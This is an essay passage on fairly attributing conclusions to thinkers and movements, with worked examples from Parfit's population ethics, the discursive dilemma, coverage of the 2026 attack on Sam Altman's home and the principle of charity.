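The model also wrote a six-step version, which ran from odor through poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution and ill health to inadequate waste management. The researchers' program translates sentences into logical formulas and determines whether one supports another, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. Longer chains made the program more accurate. It classified about 43 percent of 420 pairs correctly with no added premises and about 56 percent with four added steps, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But before the model wrote the steps, the researchers had told it whether the first sentence in each pair supported or contradicted the second. The gain therefore mainly shows that a model can write useful steps toward a conclusion somebody has already chosen.

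A language model that can write a chain of reasoning from someone's views to a conclusion can often write one to the opposite conclusion. In their umbrella paper, Feng and Hunter prompted the model to write one chain from a premise to a claim and another from the same premise to a neutral or contradictory claim. They also show how an added premise can attribute to a speaker something they didn't say. Their example links "I look forward to reading comments" to the claim that comment sections have not failed by adding that the comments are "a welcome distraction from my work", although the speaker hadn't mentioned work.

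### An audit for derivations

A user who asks a chatbot how a philosophy implies some conclusion has supplied the destination, and the model will probably find a way there. To check the result, a person or a model can go through five steps:

1. Quote the premises that the thinker stated, with their dates.
2. Write out every added premise, including the rules that connect one claim to the next.
3. Look for evidence that the thinker accepts each added premise, and mark it as accepted, rejected or unknown.
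4. Check that each step follows, and that no word changes its meaning on the way.
5. Name the weakest link, meaning the premise or step that the thinker would be most likely to refuse.

Writing out the premises before judging any of them helps, because a premise that sounds obvious in passing can look doubtful when stated on its own. The check on meanings would catch a model that turned Hume's "possible" into "might actually happen".

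### The total view

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is a good test because the arithmetic is easy and philosophers have examined every premise. It belongs to population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another, other things being equal, if it has more total welfare. Welfare is how good a life is for the person living it, and a life at zero is neither good nor bad for them.

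Compare a world of 10 billion people at welfare 80 with a world of a trillion people at welfare 1:

10 billion × 80 = 800 billion

1 trillion × 1 = 1,000 billion

The total view ranks the second world higher, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. More generally, if *n* people each have welfare *h*, a population whose members each have a lower welfare *l* has a larger sum once it exceeds *n* × *h* ÷ *l* people. In this example that threshold is 800 billion. It grows as *l* shrinks, but it stays finite as long as *l* is above zero. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compared the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which together might hold a greater mass of milk.

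Parfit derived the conclusion from a view he did not hold, so "Parfit argued that a vast population with poor lives would be better" is a misattribution. The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) is a harder case. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that, on utilitarian principles, population ought to grow past the point where average happiness is greatest, up to the point where total happiness is greatest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes him as close to acknowledging the implication. An audit of the derivation from his stated rule might look like this:

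| Added premise | Did Sidgwick accept it? |
|---|---|
| We can add up happiness across different people. | Yes. His rule depends on such a sum. |
| The happiness of people who exist only because of our choice counts. | Yes. He weighed what the extra people gain against what the others lose. |
| Enough of a lesser pleasure can outweigh any amount of a finer one. | Probably. He held that differences in the quality of pleasures come down to differences in quantity. |
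| The rule ranks imaginary populations of any size. | Unknown. The passage is about how far to encourage real populations to grow. |

The last premise is the weakest. A rule for encouraging real populations to grow might have limits that its author didn't think to mention. A model could fairly answer that Sidgwick's rule entails the Repugnant Conclusion if the rule covers imaginary populations of any size, and that he did not draw the conclusion himself.

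### Rejecting a premise

A living utilitarian, unlike Sidgwick, can revise her view, for example by ranking outcomes by average welfare instead of total welfare. The first world then ranks higher, with an average of 80 against 1. But the average view also has awkward results. Suppose a trillion people exist at welfare zero and nothing we do affects them. Adding 10 billion people at welfare 80 would raise the average to about 0.79, while adding 4 trillion people at welfare 1 would raise it to 0.80, so the average view favours adding the 4 trillion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calls this kind of result "Repugnant Addition". A defender of averages is not committed to the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it but is committed to something very like it, and a model that reports only one of these facts misleads the reader.

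Another option is to subtract a *critical level*, say 10, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. The world of 10 billion then scores 700 billion (10 billion × 70), and the world of a trillion scores minus 9,000 billion (1 trillion × −9). But a life at welfare 5, which is worth living, counts as minus 5, and a life of torment at minus 50 counts as minus 60. So on this view, adding thirteen people at welfare 5 is worse than adding one tormented person. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name unfair, because people who hold the view would regret the tormented person's existence, but he could not see how the view could be true.

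Parfit preferred to deny that enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one. On his view, each additional life barely worth living makes the world better, and the value of each added life doesn't shrink as their number grows, yet no number of them would be as good as many excellent lives. He granted that ordinary numbers can't represent this ranking, and concluded that we should not expect numbers to represent every truth about value.

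A utilitarian can also refuse to count merely possible people. On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The view holds that a person who would otherwise never exist does not gain by existing, so a trillion such people add nothing to the case for the larger world. If some people would exist in both worlds and be worse off in the larger one, the smaller world is better. But if the worlds have nobody in common, the view implies that they are equally good or impossible to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is not a very satisfactory way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since most people think the smaller world is better.

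### Rejecting a step

Giving up utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, point out that it arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal. Parfit's argument, which does not start from the total view, begins with 10 billion people at welfare 80 and adds another 10 billion at 60, without affecting anyone in the first group. These extra good lives don't seem to make things worse. A world where all 20 billion have welfare 71 seems better than this one, because average welfare is higher (71 instead of 70) and everyone is equal. So 20 billion people at 71 appear to be better than 10 billion at 80. After enough rounds of the same reasoning, we reach an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

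Someone can accept every comparison in this argument and still reject the conclusion. Parfit held that many comparisons of value are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might not be worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But being a fairly successful writer is worse than being a slightly more successful one, so "not worse than" is not transitive. If the values of populations are imprecise in the same way, one round of the argument shows only that the 20 billion are not worse than the original 10 billion, and a hundred rounds would not show that the last population is at least as good as the original. An audit that covered Parfit's views on each comparison but not the inferences between them would wrongly attribute the conclusion to him.

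### Accepting the conclusion or leaving the conflict open

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion or think it may be acceptable. *Revisiting variable value population principles* lists J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Tännsjö and Michael Huemer among them. They often argue that our intuitions are unreliable here, because nobody can properly imagine a trillion people, or because we wrongly picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Parfit replied that even if we can't imagine such numbers, we understand the belief that no number would be enough.

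*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, published in the journal *Utilitas*. They agreed on three claims. An approach to population ethics is not inadequate merely because it entails the Repugnant Conclusion. The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense. Other properties of an approach also matter, and may prove decisive. The signatories said they were neither endorsing nor opposing the conclusion or the total view, and they disagreed about the reasons for their three claims. Tännsjö, who accepts the conclusion, signed alongside people who doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to assess it. A chatbot would be wrong to cite the statement as showing that 29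 experts accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

Parfit's last position would be just as easy to misreport. Zuber and colleagues quote an article published in 2017, the year he died, in which he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". Withdrawing that reason for rejecting the conclusion doesn't amount to accepting it, and in his 2016 article he was still looking for a way to avoid it.

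A thinker can also admit that their views conflict and leave the matter open, as Parfit did in 1984. He had looked for a theory, "Theory X", that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without implying something equally bad. He said he had not found one and hoped that others would. This is a respectable reply when each of the conflicting claims has good support and nobody knows which to give up.

Until a thinker resolves a contradiction in their views, it limits what anyone can learn by deriving conclusions from them. In standard logic, a contradiction entails everything. "P" entails "P or Q", whatever Q is, and "P or Q" together with "not P" entails Q. Frege's system contained a contradiction because of a faulty axiom, so it entailed every claim he could write in its notation, including that 1 equals 2. If a thinker's stated views contradict each other, a model's answer that they "logically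 imply" any conclusion the user suggests will be true, but the user will learn nothing about the thinker from it. The useful answer is to point out the contradiction.

### Proofs, refutations and reductio

Tännsjö and the Parfit of 1984 could agree that the total view entails the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö accepts the total view and uses *modus ponens* (if P then C; P; therefore C) to infer the conclusion. Parfit rejected the conclusion and used *modus tollens* (if P then C; not C; therefore not P) to infer that the total view is false. Both arguments are valid, so we can't use logic to choose between them.

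Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, thinks it is a serious problem for philosophy that the same argument can lead one person to accept its conclusion and another to reject a premise. For example, W. V. Quine argued that there is no fact about whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to everything *except* rabbits. Hilary Putnam used a similar argument, but took the result as a refutation of the view of reality that led to it. A reader with no opinion about the view or the result learns from the dispute only that they must be accepted or rejected together. Intuitions are of limited help because an innocent-looking premise may be as strong as the conclusion it supports. Mathematicians are usually better off because they can prove their premises from axioms that everyone accepts.

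A chatbot's user is often in the position of Williamson's reader. A user who reads only that the total view entails the Repugnant Conclusion may take this as a refutation of the total view or as a proof of the conclusion. The chatbot should add that some philosophers reject the total view for this reason, while others accept the conclusion.

The refuting version resembles a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which someone assumes a claim for the sake of argument, derives something absurd from it and concludes that the claim is false. For example, a proof that there is no largest whole number starts by assuming that there is one. Adding 1 to that number gives a larger whole number, which contradicts the assumption. People who give this proof don't believe the contradiction they derive.

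The same holds when a critic uses a reductio against a person's view. The critic attributes the premises to the person and relies on the person rejecting the conclusion, since otherwise the person would have no reason to give up a premise. Parfit's argument has no force against a utilitarian who is happy to accept the larger world. A reductio is therefore a legitimate criticism, as the 1824 General Assembly recognised, but the critic misattributes a view by reporting the absurd conclusion as something the person believes. A reductio also fails as criticism of that person if it depends on a premise that only the critic holds, as the argument from Wolff's metaphysics to the deserting soldiers did.

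A reductio is also stronger when it ends in a contradiction. Frege had to change his system after Russell's letter because no one could accept the contradiction Russell had derived from it. The Repugnant Conclusion contradicts nothing in the total view, so a critic who calls it absurd is making a moral judgment that defenders of the view may not share.

### Long chains

Each added premise is another point at which the thinker might disagree. Suppose a derivation adds five premises, and the evidence makes it 80 percent likely that the thinker accepts each one. If the premises are independent, the chance that the thinker accepts all five is

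0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about 33 percent. It is 51 percent after three premises and 41 percent after four. So by the fourth premise it is already more likely than not that the thinker rejects something in the derivation, even though every premise looked like a fair guess. These percentages measure an interpreter's confidence about what the thinker accepts, not the thinker's confidence that the premises are true.

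Premises about one person's views usually aren't independent. For example, someone who adds up welfare across people is more likely than most to count merely possible people too. The probability that all the premises are true therefore depends on how they are related, as it does with the errors in a book.

The total can also hide which premises are doubtful. If a thinker is 95 percent likely to accept each of four premises and 40 percent likely to accept the fifth, the result is again about 33 percent. The fifth premise then deserves nearly all the attention, and a reader who knows this can look for evidence about it.

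### Consequences in logic and consequences in the world

Hume's accuser wrote of "Principles leading to downright Atheism". This might mean that the principles entail atheism, or that people who read them will become atheists. The first claim can be tested by reasoning from the *Treatise*, but testing the second requires studying Hume's readers. The case against Wolff also confused the two kinds of claim, since the doctrine of pre-established harmony might tempt soldiers to desert without justifying desertion.

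A doctrine can cause behaviour that it condemns. A government that adopted the total view might force its citizens to have children and make them so miserable that total welfare fell, which would be wrong on the total view. A doctrine can also entail something that never affects anyone's choices. Some signatories of the *Utilitas* statement argue that the enormous population in the Repugnant Conclusion may never be feasible, so approaches that entail that conclusion may have the same implications as their rivals for every decision we will face.

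Predictions can still be good criticism. An economist who predicts that rent control will reduce the supply of housing gives supporters who want more housing a reason to reconsider. She has not shown that they want less housing or that their principles require it. If a model writes that supporters "favour a policy that means fewer homes", it presents her prediction as part of what they favour.

Slippery slopes can be causal or logical. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several causal ones in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). For example, if a state makes gun owners register their weapons, it then has a list of who owns them, which makes it cheaper to confiscate the weapons later. Whether confiscation follows depends on voters, courts and budgets. The slope to the Repugnant Conclusion is logical. If someone accepts that a large enough gain in numbers always outweighs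 a slight loss in everyone's quality of life, and that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, they are committed, whatever governments do, to the view that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives.

A legislator who supports registration has no such commitment to confiscation. She can sincerely say she would vote against it, which is enough to establish her view, though the legislature may still vote for it after she retires.

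## Attributing views to a movement

Nobody can settle what a movement thinks by saying so, as the legislator can with her own view on confiscation. Environmentalism has no membership list, and no environmentalist can withdraw a premise for all the others. When someone writes "environmentalists believe", it may be unclear whose beliefs would make the sentence true.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to believe something, even for committees and companies, whose members are easy to list. Anthony Quinton holds that a group believes something when most of its members do. Margaret Gilbert requires the members to accept it jointly, roughly by agreeing to let it stand as the group's position. A committee can do that with a compromise that no member privately believes. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) compares Gilbert's account with that of Jennifer Lackey, who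 requires that enough of the people who run the group really believe the claim. Shokri rejects all three accounts and requires most members to believe the claim in light of the group's own considerations and to think that most other members do too.

A loose movement rarely passes Gilbert's test, because its members never meet to agree on anything. The remaining option is to count how many members accept each claim, which can give strange results when the claims are logically connected.

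### Majorities that don't add up

Suppose an environmental club has three members. Ana wants the country to close both its coal and nuclear plants. Ben wants to close the coal plants and keep the nuclear ones to replace them. Cleo fears nuclear accidents more than smoke, so she wants to close only the nuclear plants.

| Member | Close coal (P) | Close nuclear (Q) | Close both (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
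| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A chatbot could correctly report that most of the club's three members want to close the coal plants and that most want to close the nuclear plants. If it then wrote that the club wants to close both, it would attribute to the club a conclusion that two of the three reject. Each member's views are consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when someone combines their votes.

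List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract was valid, and a different majority may find that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, yet most of the judges find the defendant not liable.

In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different claim, so two of the three accept each claim, but all three vote against giving up the rise. Someone who knew only the majority view on each claim would infer a decision that no worker supports.

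The dilemma can also arise when a group draws an inference. The web page *Paradoxes* gives the example of a climate panel. A third of the panel accepts that emissions are above some threshold, that emissions above it will cause two degrees of warming, and therefore that the warming will happen. Another third accepts only the first claim, and the last third accepts only the second. Two-thirds of the panel therefore accept each premise, but two-thirds reject the conclusion.

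List and Pettit proved that replacing majority rule with another way of counting doesn't solve the problem. They considered procedures that work whatever consistent opinions each member holds, ignore who holds which opinion, and treat every proposition alike. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments are consistent, take a side on every question, and include whatever they entail.

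The proof is short for three people. In the club, P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so a procedure of this kind must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it must accept "P and Q", because it has to accept either a claim or its denial. But "P and Q" entails P, which it did not accept.

Organisations get around this by giving something up. They can let a board decide, vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, or require a larger majority. With three connected questions, a threshold above two-thirds always gives consistent answers but may leave some questions unanswered. A loose movement hasn't chosen any of these methods, so a writer who says what it "must conclude" has chosen one for it.

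The problem is smaller when the majorities are large. If 90 percent of a movement accept P and 90 percent accept Q, at least 80 percent accept both. If 60 percent accept each, the share who accept both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, and the only way to find out is to ask people about both claims together.

### Five kinds of evidence

Founding texts are easy to quote, but a movement's views can change. The German Social Democrats adopted a Marxist programme in 1891 and dropped Marxism in 1959, so the 1891 programme is a poor guide to what a member believed in 1960. A movement may also have several founding texts that contradict each other.

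*Official statements* have a date and an identifiable issuer. They commit the organisation, but its members may think otherwise. The Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong, and most American Catholics disagree. An organisation's statements can also conflict with each other, because different majorities may adopt them at different times. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut all other spending.

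Surveys come closest to showing what members think, if the researchers can decide who counts as a member. But the people who respond tend to be the movement's more enthusiastic participants. And if the questions cover only premises, the answers can't show who accepts the conclusion, as Ana's club illustrates.

Leading figures explain their reasons at length, which makes them the most useful source for working out how a movement's views follow from one another. But they may not represent the movement, since usually nobody elected them and journalists quote the people who speak most vividly. A reader may also admire a leader's account of a problem and reject the proposed solution.

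*Conduct* is harder to fake than words, especially when it requires sacrifice, but the same conduct fits several beliefs. Members of an animal-welfare society who never break into farms may think that break-ins are wrong, that they don't help, or that they lead to prison.

Statements by a movement's leaders and organisations probably deserve the most weight in deciding what it argues, and surveys in deciding how many people accept that argument. If the two sources conflict, an accurate attribution has to name the part of the movement it describes.

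### The attack on Sam Altman's house

On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that he faced charges of attempted murder and attempted arson and pleaded not guilty. They also reported that officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

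Some commentators called the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home an activist from PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that he had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It added that none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous, and that he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. If PauseAI's own account is right, calling him a "PauseAI activist" was a misattribution.

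Other writers generalized from the suspect to everyone who shares the fear. On the evidence of a handful of incidents, RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) says of "the AI doomers" that "they have begun visiting violence upon the offices of California tech companies". This mistakenly treats the most extreme member as representative of the whole group.

The error is easy to make because the news covers violence but rarely ordinary membership. Suppose a movement has 20,000 members and three of them commit attacks. A reader who hears about the movement only after attacks will have heard about just those three, who are 0.015 percent of its members. Language models learn from the same news, and their tendency to caricature groups may make the error worse.

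*You can't trust violence*, by an advocate of reducing AI risk, draws a comparison with the word "ecoterrorist". A few people committed arson or drove spikes into trees to stop loggers, and the word they inspired made environmentalists in general seem more radical than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, avoided generalising in this way about his opponents. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he complained that some people who favour faster AI development were taunting activists to turn violent, but added that these were "bad apples and not a bad barrel".

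The reverse error is to let the most presentable spokesperson stand for the whole movement. At least one person with a serious role in it has been a cause for concern. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that OpenAI told staff to shelter in place in November 2025, after callers told police that a co-founder of a smaller group, Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Unlike the man who posted 34 messages on a forum, he was a leader. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence.

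### The premises the charge needs

Critics have made at least two different charges: that the belief *implies* support for violence, and that it *causes* violence. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, for example, made the second charge when it blamed the movement for "a new wave of political violence".

The first charge has intuitive force because writing letters to Congress can look like a strangely mild response from someone who thinks a few companies are about to kill everyone, including their own children. Some critics run the argument in reverse and conclude that adherents can't really believe this, since they aren't violent. *You can't trust violence* quotes a typical version: "If you really thought AI could kill everyone, you'd be bombing AI companies". The reversed argument needs the same added premises as the original.

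The essay *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* lists some of the practical ones. With the moral premise included, the charge needs at least these four:

1. An attack that an individual could carry out would prevent the catastrophe or usefully delay it.
2. The backlash would not raise the risk by more than the attack lowered it.
3. No lawful course has a better chance.
4. No moral rule forbids the attack, whatever it would achieve.

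Yudkowsky mainly denies that attacking AI companies or researchers would save anyone. If one company closed, he argues, its competitors would buy the chips it would have used. If one researcher stopped work, somebody else would find the same result a few months later. Even shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people, because everybody would still die, just slightly later. He compares an attack to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is.

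He also denies the second and third premises. He argues that violence frightens the public and the politicians whose support the movement needs, and that only an international ban that governments enforce everywhere could stop the technology. Another opponent of violence argues in *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* that attacks would drive cautious people out of AI research and leave the risk-takers in charge. On this argument, even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 98 percent has a great deal to lose if it rises to 99.

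The factual case against violence is good but not conclusive. *You can't trust violence* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often. But its writer admits that Chenoweth and Stephan studied struggles for independence or regime change, and AI policy is a much narrower goal. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the American revolutionaries won by force, and that successful movements tend to hide or excuse their violence afterwards. One reader who had reviewed studies of protests was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work.

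A reply that relied only on the futility of an attack would leave open whether an attack that worked would be acceptable. Yudkowsky says he chose the futility argument because it answers everyone, including people who would not be convinced by being told that his side has morals. This explains his choice of argument, but to infer that he would approve of a successful attack, a critic needs a further premise that Yudkowsky never stated.

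Others deny the fourth premise. PauseAI wrote that "Violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy organisation concerned with AI risk, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Neither statement depends on whether violence works. But a reader who replied to Yudkowsky came close to accepting the premise, writing that when people have no other recourse, we should "neither expect nor hope" that they will all refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

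Adherents can therefore reject violence for different reasons, which makes the workers' vote relevant again. For example, one adherent might deny only that an attack would work, another only that lawful means are hopeless, and a third only that morality permits an attack. All three would oppose violence, but all three would also accept the premise about backlash, and two of the three would accept each of the other premises. A model that combined the majority opinions on each premise would report that the movement supports attacks, even though none of the three does.

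The belief that AI poses a risk of extinction is also much more widespread than the activism. Sam Altman, an AI executive, signed a 2023 public statement calling the reduction of that risk a global priority. Taking the risk seriously is not enough to commit a person to attacking AI executives, since it would then commit Altman to attacking himself.

### Airstrikes and the word "violence"

Yudkowsky does not oppose all force. In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he proposed an international ban and said that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

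Opponents have often quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he says he never used. The phrase leaves out that a government would carry out the strike, and only after someone had violated a treaty. Without those conditions, it becomes a call that a man with a truck bomb could act on.

In a debate after the attack, the critic John Alioto argued that the original words were still violent rhetoric. Shapira, his opponent, granted that the proposal includes violence as a last resort but called this "standard for any governance proposal". Yudkowsky makes the point by arguing that lawful force is predictable, so people can avoid it by obeying the law.

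Shapira is right that every enforced law ultimately rests on force. But most laws don't carry a risk of nuclear war, and a critic can reasonably find the proposal reckless. An accurate report would say that Yudkowsky supports military enforcement of a treaty and opposes attacks by individuals, and that these views are his own. PauseAI took its name from a different March 2023 text, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute.

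### Are the denials sincere, and does the rhetoric cause violence?

After an attack, any organisation linked to the suspect has a strong motive to condemn it, so condemnations alone are fairly weak evidence. The groups' earlier actions are better evidence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had expelled the future founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. When Stop AI's co-founder went missing, the group alerted security at the major AI companies and said publicly that he might be a danger to others, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. *You can't trust violence* reports that its writer also phoned the companies' security teams. According to Stop AI, months before the April attack, the man accused of it asked on the group's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped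 posting when told it would.

None of this answers the second charge, that the rhetoric moves a few people to violence whether or not the speakers intend it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that if well-known figures keep predicting the end of humanity, nobody should be surprised when a follower does something extreme. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes a milder version of this argument. The argument is plausible. Even *You can't trust violence*, which guesses that movements usually turn violent in response to oppression, lists the bombing of abortion clinics as an exception.

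PauseAI predicts the opposite, that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. The suspect's history is consistent with both views, since he sought out two of these communities and both warned him about violent talk. One case can't show how many people the rhetoric has provoked or how many the groups have calmed.

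If Weiss-Blatt is right, activists have a reason to change how they talk, but it doesn't follow that they support violence. She drew this distinction herself when she said of a film in which Elmore warns of human extinction that Elmore is "never advocating violence" but "is raising the stakes about doom".

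## Charitable reading, reconstruction and the straw man

Weiss-Blatt criticised Elmore's film but still described Elmore's view of violence accurately. The usual advice for being this fair is to follow the *principle of charity*, which means choosing the most reasonable interpretation of a speaker's words that the evidence allows. Philosophers developed the principle to explain how people understand each other at all. In debates, people use it as a rule of courtesy, and the courteous interpretation is sometimes not what the speaker meant.

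### Charity as a condition of understanding

The philosopher N. L. Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, in a paper on how names come to refer to people. In his example, described by Siantonas (2023), a man called Charles makes five statements about someone he calls "Caesar": that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and married Boudica. Nobody fits all five, but Julius Caesar fits four and Boudica's husband fits one. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the most of Charles's statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

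Counting true statements can pick out the wrong person. The American philosopher Saul Kripke later pointed out that many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind had found them first. Wilson's rule implies that these people are talking about Dedekind and are right, but they are plainly talking about Peano and are mistaken.

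W. V. Quine cited Wilson in *Word and Object* (1960) and applied the idea to whole languages. He imagined a linguist translating the speech of a remote people with no dictionary, interpreter or related language. If her translation has them calmly asserting contradictions, she should suspect the translation. An English speaker who answers "yes and no" when you ask whether it's raining probably means that it's drizzling. Quine argued that, past a certain degree of silliness, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. Elisa Freschi, a scholar of Indian philosophy, reasons in the same way about old texts. *Freschi on the principle of charity*, from History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps, quotes her as writing that we are more likely to have misunderstood a theory than to have found a preposterous one.

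Donald Davidson thought that we can't understand a speaker without charity. To learn what she believes from what she says, you need to know what her words mean, which in turn requires knowing which beliefs she is expressing. Davidson's solution was to assume that she is mostly right about the things around her. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a "yawl", which is a similar two-masted boat with its rear mast further back. If his eyes are good and the view is clear, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch than that he misjudged the position of the mast.

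Davidson told an interviewer that "charity" was a misnomer, because kindness has nothing to do with it. People must share many beliefs even to disagree. Two astronomers who dispute whether the Earth moves must agree on a good deal about the Earth, or they would be talking about different things. But the shared beliefs are mostly ordinary ones, about things like rain and boats, and any particular statement could still be false or bizarre. The argument therefore can't rule out that a philosopher meant a strange doctrine.

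A charitable reader may do better to look for beliefs that make sense in the thinker's position than for true ones. Richard Grandy (1973) imagined Paul, who arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is out in the garden, and he happens to be one. Paul's remark is true if he meant the man in the garden, but he obviously meant the man in front of him. Grandy proposed that we ascribe the beliefs a person would intelligibly form in the speaker's position, including the false ones. Siantonas similarly concludes that we make best sense of people by taking them to believe well rather than truly. This version of charity suits old texts much better, since a medieval astronomer could reason very well and still conclude that the sun goes round the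 Earth.

### Charity as good manners

A guide from Lander University recommends understanding a view in its clearest and most credible form before assessing it. That is good advice for finding out whether a conclusion is true, because refuting a clumsy argument for it does not refute the better ones. But the best argument may not be the one the speaker gave.

In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey imagine an exchange about the Westboro Baptist Church, whose members picket soldiers' funerals with signs that call the deaths God's punishment for America's tolerance of homosexuality. Sally calls the church's views ridiculous. Priscilla answers that its members are really suggesting that the nation's fate depends on the moral fibre of its people.

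Priscilla's kind of charity produces a claim more worth discussing, but it is a poor interpretation because it replaces the picketers' claim with her own. The picketers write in ordinary English and repeat the message from one funeral to the next, and nothing suggests that they use the words differently from anyone else. Davidson's kind of charity therefore leads to the ugly reading.

### What the author could have accepted

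Historians of philosophy have argued about this for decades, because the thinkers they study can't correct them. In 1969 Quentin Skinner, an English historian of political thought, proposed a strict limit. He wrote that no one can be said to have meant something that he "could never be brought to accept as a correct description" of what he meant (quoted in Hatfield's review of *Philosophy and Its History*). One of Skinner's examples was Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who contrasted the ruler's executive role with the people's role as lawmaker. Modern commentators asked whether Marsilius supported the separation of powers. But the doctrine that liberty depends on keeping those powers in different hands took shape long after his death, so he cannot have meant to take either side.

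Skinner also attacked the habit of forcing everything an author wrote into one system. A discussion under History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps' *Rule 2 for history of philosophy* interprets his target as this habit, not charity in general.

His rule restricts only claims about what an author meant. A critic may still argue that Marsilius's principles support the separation of powers, as long as the critic presents this as a derived claim. The rule also covers questions that nobody ever put to the author, not just views the author disavowed.

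Its weak point is the phrase "brought to accept". Marsilius might accept many modern descriptions after a year of teaching, and the rule doesn't specify how much teaching to allow. Kevin Harrelson (2014), in another review of *Philosophy and its History*, calls the test "awkward" and "inscrutable". Hatfield describes an alternative by Mogens Lærke, who would let historians ascribe only positions that somebody stated at the time, including readings that the author rejected. Under this test, Lange's reading of Wolff as a fatalist is one legitimate account of what Wolff's books meant in the 1720s. That reading helps explain why the king exiled Wolff, but it does little to show what Wolff thought. Hatfield also worries that Lærke's test may exclude an idea so bold that none of the author's contemporaries noticed it.

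In *The historiography of philosophy* (1984), the American philosopher Richard Rorty advised scholars to do both historical reading and *rational reconstruction*, the restating of a thinker's position at its most coherent, but to "do them separately". He was responding to an apparent dilemma, in which scholars either commit anachronism by making dead philosophers answer modern questions, or keep them in their own time and perhaps only make their mistakes look less silly.

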